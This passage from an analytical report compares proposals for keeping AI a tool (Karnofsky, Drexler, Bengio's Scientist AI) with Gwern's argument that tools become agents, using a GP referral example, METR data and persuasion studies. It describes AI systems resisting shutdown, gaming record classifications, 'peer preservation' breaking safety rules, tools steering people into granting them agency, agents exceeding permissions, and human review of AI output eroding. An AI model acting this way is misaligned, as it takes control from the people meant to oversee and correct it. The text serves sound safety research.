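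The two documents are closer than this suggests. The 2025 note uses the word "tool" to distinguish AI from a person, but it also denies that technology is neutral, because products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners and regulators. For example, whoever sets the 3% threshold in a risk calculator makes part of the doctor's decision, even if she signs each referral herself. So an AI that meets this report's definition of a tool can still shape the judgement it is supposed to support.

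### Automation and collaboration

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika make a secular argument based on how machines differ from people. They distinguish automation tools, such as an automatic transmission, which do a job without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as a stethoscope, which work only if the user supplies expertise. The same AI may automate one task and collaborate on another, but they think it can't do both at once in the same task.

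Their main example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot disengaged, as designed, and handed control to startled pilots who had little recent practice flying by hand. Amid many warnings, they stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and it crashed.

A heads-up display combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and speed into one graphic in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot still does the flying, so their hands are already on the controls if the display fails during a landing. Autor and Manyika report that aircraft have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing.

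A referral agent that booked all the easy cases and passed only the strange ones to a doctor would resemble the autopilot. The doctor would get the hardest decisions while losing practice at the ordinary ones. How much skill people lose this way is an empirical question. The equivalent of the heads-up display might be a screen that showed her, during the consultation, how the patient's weight and blood count had changed over ten years.

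The second example is CheXpert, a system for reading chest X-rays. In an experiment it outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika partly blame the design, because CheXpert lacked the patient's history and could not discuss disagreements. They may be right, but this failure doesn't show that radiologists would have done better with a system built for collaboration.

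They also argue that a machine that works with people can be less reliable than one that works alone. Nobody would accept a lift that regularly got stuck between floors, but a stethoscope can be useful without being infallible because the doctor interprets what she hears. This holds only if she can tell when the tool is misleading, which the radiologists apparently couldn't.

Autor and Manyika think AI is a valuable partner because it is "not like us". It can take in thousands of medical journals, while an expert contributes context, tacit knowledge and ethical intuition. They don't claim that these differences in ability are permanent or that collaboration is better in itself. They recommend collaboration for jobs that AI can't yet do alone, and in August 2025 they expected this limitation to last for most of the next decade. If a machine became reliable enough at referrals, their reasoning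 would favour automating them, just as the automatic transmission automated gear changes.

### Karnofsky's tool

Safety arguments don't depend on the machine being worse than a person at anything. Holden Karnofsky made one in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), his critique of a research organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Its researchers worried that an agent relentlessly pursuing some quantity would cause disaster if its makers had specified that quantity slightly wrongly. Karnofsky asked why anyone would have to build such a system as an agent.

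A tool and an agent, as he described them, both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter $P$, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions also score well. The user can pick one of those, change $P$ and run the calculation again, or ignore the summary.

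Suppose a GP practice has 400 patients with bowel symptoms, 12 of whom have cancer, and asks a system to miss as few cancers as possible. Referring all 400 would catch all 12 cancers but put 388 people through needless investigations. Referring only the 100 patients whose estimated risk is above 3% might catch 9 cancers, with 91 needless investigations. Because $P$ counts only missed cancers, the agent books investigations for all 400. The tool makes the same calculation and ranks the same plan first, but the doctor sees that it involves 388 needless investigations and realises that she asked for the wrong thing.

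The tool is safer because a person reviews the plan before anything happens, but this helps only if she can recognise what is wrong with it. The number 388 is hard to miss, but she could easily overlook a harmful step in a plan with thousands of parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that a tool capable of such planning might still be dangerous. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools.

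Karnofsky also argued that there is no reason to expect Google Maps to trick its users, because it doesn't maximise anything that depends on whether they take its route. This is less obviously true of a chatbot, because developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers that people like. A chatbot with no access to a booking system is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it may still have learned to tell a doctor that her first impression was right even when it was wrong.

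### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler addressed part of this problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that advice can be very good without being designed to win acceptance. Developers can score a plan by how well it would work if adopted, not by how likely anyone is to adopt it. Training a system this way doesn't reward it for making the plan sound attractive.

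Drexler's larger proposal was to organise advanced AI as a large collection of services, rather than as the single agent able to do everything that most people pictured when they imagined superintelligence. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, as a translation program does. When somebody needed a new kind of task done, other services would help to design, train and test a system for it. The collection would be generally intelligent because it could keep producing new services, and no single part would need a lasting goal of its own.

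Drexler's proposal differs slightly from tool AI because some of his services act, and a self-driving car could be one of them. For the 400 patients, one service might only estimate risks and another might only draft letters. A third might book appointments without approval, but only for patients on a list that a doctor had signed. It would be a small agent by this report's definition. Its safety would come from having a narrow job and no instruction to reduce missed cancers.

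LLMs only partly fit this picture, because one general model now does many of the jobs for which Drexler expected separate systems. But he also argued that a system with broad knowledge need not have broad goals, and an operator can still give the model a small task and end the session when it finishes. The greater difficulty is that services can be connected. If the risk estimates went straight to the booking service, and the results of the investigations went straight back to adjust the estimates, the practice would have built an agent from parts that each looked harmless.

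### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove goals from the most capable part of an AI system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

In that version it has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Neither is supposed to settle on one theory while others remain plausible. In simplified form, the probability of a claim $y$ given the data $D$ is

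$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid T)$$

where $T$ stands for each theory in turn and the theories don't overlap. Suppose a GP asks whether her patient will still be losing weight in three months if nobody treats her. The world model gives cancer a probability of 6%, an inflamed bowel 34% and grief 60%. If cancer would make continued weight loss 90% likely, inflammation 70% and grief 20%, the answer is 0.054 + 0.238 + 0.12, or about 41%. The GP can also see which theories produced that figure. Nothing in the calculation depends on what she does with it.

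Bengio and his co-authors proposed this because they think the risks of agency grow with ability. An agent whose only aim is to reduce missed cancers might find that it could lower the count by changing how the practice's records classify them. An agent with almost any goal also has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. And an LLM that learns to imitate people may pick up their drives along with their knowledge. *AI Safety* (2026) connects this with "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs, although this doesn't help with their assigned task.

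*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a formal safety argument. The central component is now a "Predictor" that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in its data. It can answer directly or average over explanatory statements suggested by a second component, the "Explainer". Two requirements are meant to prevent the Predictor from having goals.

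The first requirement is contextualisation, which separates what somebody claimed from what was true in the data before training. For example, a medical record may contain the words "no rectal bleeding". The Predictor would receive this as the fact that the patient told her GP there was no bleeding, and would treat whether she had bled as unknown. It could then allow for the possibility that she was too embarrassed to report it. Similarly, it would treat a person's stated wish as something to explain, whereas an ordinary LLM might learn to express the same wish.

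The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that what happens after somebody uses an answer must never influence which answers the training strengthens. If developers rewarded the Predictor whenever doctors acted on its warnings, it would learn to exaggerate. Rewarding it for forecasts that came true after a doctor had read them would also be a problem, because "she will be in hospital within a month" might alarm the doctor into admitting her. As an extra precaution against such self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users ask what would happen if the AI had no influence.

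A practical drawback of consequence invariance is that it forbids selecting a Predictor by the effects of its answers. For example, a hospital could not try five versions and keep the one whose advice led to the fewest missed cancers. It could still check all five against the diagnoses of past patients.

The Predictor doesn't act. If the system needs to do something, a separate program called the scaffold takes the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor then serves as a guardrail by estimating how likely each action is to cause a specified harm. The system compares the probability of harm if it goes ahead, $p_1$, with the probability if it does nothing, $p_0$, and withholds the action or answer if

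$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where people choose the threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a 1% chance of harm from doing nothing, an action with a 1.2% chance of harm scores 0.18 and goes ahead. One with a 2% chance scores 0.70, and the system blocks it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. Intuitively, serious harm would require the Predictor to understate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If a plan could succeed only when the Predictor understated the danger on 20 questions, and each error had an independent one-in-two chance of occurring, all 20 would occur together about once in a million times. Real errors are often not independent, because one false belief can distort many answers. Bengio and colleagues allow for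 some accidental clustering, but argue that training without rewards for consequences does not systematically push errors towards the dangerous combinations.

The paper acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A Predictor that gave the GP a risk of 1% when the true risk was 6%, because its data contained too few patients like hers, would still pass the safety test. The paper also states what contextualisation has to achieve, but doesn't give a complete method for doing it.

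The argument also does not guarantee the safety of agents built around the Predictor, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a current research direction. On its research page, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, each a matter of degree. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

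Scientist AI could therefore support human judgement or replace some of it. A GP who asks the Predictor for a probability is using a tool. If a scaffold booked appointments whenever the Predictor's estimate of their safety passed a threshold, the whole system would be an agent, and people would contribute only the goal and the threshold. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

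### The same request to each design

The practice with 400 patients shows how far these proposals differ. Suppose it gives each system the request "help us miss fewer bowel cancers".

| Design | What the system would do | What it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider's partner | Search the records and test a doctor's hunch about which patients the practice tends to miss | Forming the hunch and judging the result |
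| Autor and Manyika's collaboration tool | Show a doctor the relevant trends while she talks to the patient | The examination and the referral |
| Karnofsky's tool | Rank possible plans and report that the top one means 388 needless investigations | Choosing a plan and carrying it out |
| Drexler's services | Estimate risks, draft letters and perhaps book the patients on a signed list, as separate jobs | Commissioning each job and setting its limits |
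| Scientist AI's Predictor | Estimate each patient's risk and the likely effects of any plan put to it | The goal, the acceptable risk and, unless there is a scaffold, every action |
| An ordinary agent | Book all 400 patients | Discovering the problem when the hospital complains |

The last row assumes an agent that takes its instructions literally. A good LLM agent would probably notice that 388 needless investigations were too many and ask what the practice wanted. People who favour keeping AI as a tool would reply that the practice shouldn't have to rely on the agent to do so.

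The Vatican's rule would require a doctor to decide each referral herself, so she could use Karnofsky's tool or the Predictor. She could perhaps also use Drexler's booking service, as long as she really considered every name on the list.

### If machines came to reason as people do

Licklider's division of labour would be weakened most. If a machine could form hypotheses and judge results as well as a doctor, while still calculating millions of times faster, the doctor would have little left to contribute. Autor and Manyika's case would also weaken, one task at a time, because they value the partnership for letting each side supply what the other lacks. A machine that reasoned just like a doctor might still be worth consulting for a second opinion, but no longer because it reasoned differently from people.

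The Vatican already assumes that a future machine might seem truly intelligent, and its objection is that the machine would not be a person. New evidence about machine reasoning therefore can't weaken or support its position.

Karnofsky's and Drexler's proposals would also still make sense. A conscientious human clerk who took "miss as few cancers as possible" literally could also book 400 appointments, and a doctor would be right to ask for the list first. Scientist AI might even become more attractive, because people sometimes deceive others to advance their own interests, and Bengio and his co-authors fear a machine that combines this tendency with superhuman abilities.

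The argument from difference and the argument from risk are in tension. If Jaeger is right that algorithms can't have goals of their own, there is less reason to fear that an AI will develop hidden ones. If AI systems can acquire drives by imitating people, they are less different from us than the argument from difference supposes. Someone can still accept both arguments, because an AI could do damage while pursuing goals it was given. But evidence that machines are starting to decide more like humans would weaken the argument from difference and could strengthen the argument from risk.

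Scientist AI also depends on the claim that a system can understand the world extremely well without wanting anything. Human scientists choose which questions to pursue, often because they care about the answer. LawZero's solution is to have a generator propose ideas and a neutral estimator judge them. If nobody could build a really good generator without giving it goals, the estimator would have to supervise an agent after all.

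## The case that tools will give way to agents

AI software remains a tool only as long as its owner wants it to. A GP practice with software that estimates risks, drafts letters and connects to the hospital's booking system could change a setting to let it book referrals too. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that owners will keep making this change. He thinks agents earn more than tools because no person slows them down, and become more capable because they can choose what to compute, look up and try.

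### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule for working out how much a whole process gains when engineers speed up part of it. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time and software does the rest $s$ times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a referral takes a doctor 20 minutes, of which the final reading and signing take two. Software that cut the other 18 minutes to 18 seconds would make the process 8.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast software couldn't make it more than ten times faster, because the doctor would still need her two minutes. As the software improves, those two minutes become a larger share of the total, and the practice has more to gain by leaving her out.

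Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If human approval causes half the delay in a firm's trades, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, and rivals without an approval step will get to the deals first. Such a firm might even prefer an agent that is worse than a person in other ways. Gwern also thinks advice was only ever a substitute for what customers wanted. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to reach their destination, preferably without driving.

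This pressure is weaker for referrals. Microseconds can matter in trading, but a patient who may wait two weeks for an investigation won't notice a two-minute check. The checks would still burden the doctor, since reviewing 400 patients would take her more than 13 hours, but rival practices can't easily take her patients by skipping the checks.

### Choosing what to find out

Gwern puts more weight on the argument about intelligence. A system that only learns to predict from fixed data is limited to what the data contain. One that makes choices as it learns can focus on the informative parts of an input, work longer on hard problems, ask for particular examples and run experiments.

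A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a program shows a doctor invented patients to learn, to within one percentage point, the level of risk at which she refers, and suppose she is perfectly consistent. If the program picks risks at random between 0% and 100%, it will probably need a hundred patients or more before two of them fall close enough on either side of her threshold. If it chooses the risks, it can start at 50%, move to 25% if she refers that patient or 75% if she doesn't, and keep halving the range. Seven patients are enough, because seven halvings narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

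AlphaGo shows the same advantage in a harder setting. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Self-play let it explore positions that never appeared in the records. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain terrible strategies, because good players don't use them and so the records contain no replies to them. A medical tool trained on ordinary consultations could have similar gaps.

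Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool: an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can refrain from every action except giving an answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough training to learn when acting doesn't help, and Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing. The proof therefore concerns the best possible agent, and a hospital can't use it to determine whether this year's agent is better than this year's tool.

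A bigger problem is that Gwern counts very different things as actions. Choosing which of a patient's records to read, or how long to work on her case, does nothing to the patient. A system that makes these choices and then only gives the doctor a recommendation is still a tool. It can therefore have much of the extra intelligence without permission to book anything.

Gwern answers that no sharp line separates a program from its surroundings. A colonoscopy supports his view because it is both a very good test for bowel cancer and an invasive procedure. A system that must ask before ordering one will learn more slowly than a system that can order it directly. But a hospital could let the system read anything and require approval only for steps that affect patients.

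### Plans that nobody can check

Karnofsky's case for tools relied on a person reviewing the plan before it was carried out. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objects that this makes a difficult design problem sound easy. A general planning system has to work out what its user wants, predict the results of different actions, search among far more plans than it can examine, and explain its choice. Each of these steps can go wrong even if the system never carries out a plan.

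A machine's explanation may not help a person check its recommendation. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people may not even be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted, so they would have to take the answer on trust.

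Developers could require plans that people understand, but then the system would select explanations partly for their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The example is contrived, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain. Bengio tries to prevent this kind of failure with his rule that training must ignore the consequences of answers.

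Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally develops as an adviser. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. He thought engineers involve a person only where that person's contribution is worth the effort of including them, which it usually isn't. He still thought a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, and he didn't conclude that agents were safer. But he thought building a safe planning tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

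Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, made a further argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, which include the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might simply arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

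The practice with 400 patients could easily get such a plan if it asked how to miss fewer cancers without hiring anyone, because the most efficient answer may well be to let the software book the referrals. The software needs no hidden motive to rank this plan first, and a practice manager might have thought of it anyway. Armstrong goes further and writes that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. His claim needs an extra assumption about how developers trained the tool, because a tool can rank a plan first without wanting it to happen.

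A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop. Armstrong replied that the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't prevent the plan itself from creating an agent. Another commenter asked him to say exactly when a tool becomes an agent before speculating about how it might fail. He agreed that the two categories blur in the middle, and that working out how far his simple example applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

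None of these arguments depends on machines resembling brains. Amdahl's law applies whether a mind or a spreadsheet does the fast part of the process, and a planning program can recommend that it be given more authority even if it has nothing at stake. Even if Jaeger is right that algorithms never truly choose, firms could still let them make decisions that doctors now sign off on.

### How much agency adds, and who can refuse it

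The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he rejects Gwern's view of where intelligence comes from. He thinks most of it comes from training very large models to predict fixed data, and that a comparatively thin layer on top makes the model useful as a chatbot or an agent.

Barak had chatbots such as GPT-3.5 in mind, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing, which implies that it had not yet done so. That fits Barak's picture, although a small share of the computing can still make a large difference to what a system can do.

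If Barak is right, a very capable tool is possible, and Gwern's claim that tools must fall behind in intelligence looks weaker. But such a tool would also be easy to turn into an agent. A hospital that already has an excellent predictor would need to add only the thin layer and permission to make bookings, so less economic pressure would be needed to bring about the change.

Institutions can refuse that permission. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. A legal rule removes part of that pressure, because if every practice needs a doctor's signature, no practice loses out to rivals by getting one. This should work better for hospitals under one regulator than for armies, which have no common regulator. Gwern reports that the US Air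 Force struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure seemed to be leading the overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

### Agents at work in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence for Gwern's forecast comes from software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, then estimates the length at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing the task. By May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the existing tasks could no longer support them. Agents were also typically several times faster than people at the tasks they completed, so waiting for a person delays the work more, relative to the time the task itself takes.

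This measure, known as the time horizon, doesn't show how long an agent can safely work alone. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when the scoring considered the work as a whole. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and an agent can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner could hand over the tasks it always completed, but only if somebody could identify them in advance.

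METR's later results show the same unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gwern's method of improvement, trying things and learning from the result, works best where somebody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded, which often isn't possible, as with a referral.

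Evidence from inside AI companies also gives reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. He finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's conclusion that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but that human researchers remained in control and mostly gained by using models as research assistants. So people can gain a great deal from AI while still directing the work, though METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

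Agents are spreading unevenly among ordinary firms. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reported that use also varied by type of work, from 12% of respondents in IT to 3% in manufacturing.

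The share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings was 37%, the same as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. If agents were already replacing tools, one might expect that share to have risen. The figure covers all kinds of AI, and firms may adopt agents before they profit from them, but it gives little support to the idea that a firm without agents can't survive.

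*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company adopts it. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

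| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This is the bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts. The company relieved it mostly by moving review to machines, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

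It is less clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and the added work included new features and bug fixes as well as routine changes. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on AI spending. The case shows how approval can weaken when output grows, but not that it always will.

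Wider data on code review are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review tended to decline as evidence of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a few very active contributors may explain much of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written changes received no review, and another in which reviewed AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. So people don't always approve AI-written code without checking it, but checking it properly may take them longer, which adds to the pressure to stop.

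During 2026, agents also exceeded their permissions in several incidents, and developers paused some of their work. Companies can evidently slow down at times despite the pressure towards agents.

### When an adviser changes minds

Letting a person make the final choice helps only if the tool's advice leaves them free to make it. Gwern thinks even Google Maps is less passive than it looks. Its directions change the traffic it then reports on, and Google presumably tests versions on users and keeps those that increase use. If so, Google selects the map for its effects on drivers, even though the map doesn't steer the car.

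YouTube made a similar change on purpose when it switched from predicting which video a user would watch next to using reinforcement learning, which takes into account the later effects of recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. Users of such a system still decide what to click, but the researcher said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

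Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far an AI can move people by conversation alone. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. These debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised donations to charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

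The advantage seems to come from quantity. AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

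These systems had instructions to persuade, which a medical adviser would not have. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue, so a GP reading about bowel cancer should be harder to mislead. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is more reassuring for election campaigns than for medicine, where a doctor may sign a referral within minutes of reading the advice.

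An adviser can therefore do harm even if it can't act. A doctor who receives 37 claims about a patient, roughly the number AI made in each of these conversations, may approve a bad plan because it looks thorough. Shorter and slower advice might help, since limiting AI to a human pace removed its advantage over the coached debaters. But this would give up some of the speed people buy AI for, and by Gwern's reasoning many customers would choose the faster adviser.

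### What will happen and what should

Gwern's argument is a forecast of what firms, armies and customers will do. Evidence from software supports it fairly well, and evidence from other work supports it less. But even a correct forecast wouldn't show that people should build agents. Similarly, doping may help an athlete win. That explains why doping spreads and why a ban has to be enforced with drug tests, but it doesn't make doping a good idea.

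Someone who wants agents to replace tools has to show that agents do better for the people affected. Higher earnings aren't enough, because a private clinic that charges for each investigation would earn most from an agent that booked all 400 patients for one.

If Gwern is right about competition, good design alone won't keep AI a tool. A rule to keep it one would also have to bind competitors and require more than a signature, since many reviewers at the software company approved changes without comment. If a proper check takes two minutes, a doctor can do at most 30 an hour. If a hospital's records show her approving 200 an hour, she can't be checking them all properly, and the AI is no longer a tool.

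## Whether machines are coming to decide as humans do

Functionalists hold that a suitable machine could decide as people do. Whether anyone is building one matters for the argument that AI should be a tool, because a machine that reasoned just like a doctor would no longer supply what she lacks. Engineers could bring machines closer to people by training them to make the choices people make, giving them the steps of human reasoning, or copying the brain.

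### A model trained on ten million choices

The best-known attempt to copy human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what they won. During training, they scored Centaur only on how well it predicted the key presses and other responses, so it learned to predict what a participant would do next.

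The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on participants left out of its training data, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, because $e^{-0.44}$ is 0.64. The other two scores correspond to 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

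A model of human choice should also work on experiments it wasn't trained on. One of the tests used the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate habit from planning. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet on 70% of flights and to the other ship's planet on 30%. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of having some drifts slowly. Suppose ship A makes one of its rare flights to ship B's planet, and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats what worked will pick ship A again, but someone who plans will switch to ship B, which is more likely to reach that planet.

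Centaur had trained on the spaceship version, so the researchers tested it on a version with magic carpets. They also tested it on a game with three options, where the closest training experiments had two. A third test used logic problems, a subject they had kept out of the training data. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities for the choice people made. The rows aren't comparable because the tests offered different ranges of answers.

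| New test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Reward game with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

When Centaur played the spaceship game itself, with its own choices fed back to it, some runs relied purely on habit, some purely on planning and some on both, much as people do. In economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with matched statistics with only 35%, so it had learned something about people in particular.

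Binz and colleagues then tried to use the numbers inside Centaur to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people scanned while playing the two-step task. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

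The headline of Helmholtz Munich's announcement of its own research, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, goes further than these results support. A model's numbers can help predict brain activity simply because both change in response to the same event, such as a win after a run of losses.

### Whether Centaur takes a shortcut

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the answers. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model might predict them from the sequence of key presses without understanding the experiment. They altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best by deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the key presses, or replacing the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

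Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions, though they also found that every alteration made its predictions significantly worse.

The instruction to answer J is a weaker test of understanding than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict what a participant would do, and the rest of the text showed a participant who kept pressing other keys. A good predictor would infer that this person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur's failure to answer J shows that it wasn't behaving like someone taking part in the experiment, but it may still have understood the instruction.

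Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut more thoroughly, though on smaller relatives of Centaur. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages. For eight of the models, across 27 experiments, they calculated how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

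Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the score a model would get by guessing evenly among them. With two options, that score is about 0.69. A model that went from 0.49 on the full text to 0.59 on the altered text would have kept about half its advantage over guessing.

Without instructions, the models kept 84%. The researchers then also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and $R$ fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the key presses, it was −26%. So these models relied mostly on what the participants saw and what happened to them, as a model of decision-making should. Some of the drop may have occurred because such vague transcripts were new to the models, but a model that needed only the key presses would have scored higher.

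The researchers also shuffled the order of past trials. This barely affected the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent. Shuffling did affect the predictions when people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, because each offer in that experiment depended on the previous answer.

In the same study, such training often carried over poorly to new situations. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on the original experiments. But on eighteen experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training. Centaur itself may do better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later tested it on tasks from a larger collection that it had not trained on. Its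 match with human choices improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but consistent gain. This partly answers the complaint about shortcuts, but not the complaint that Centaur explains nothing.

### Predicting a choice and making one

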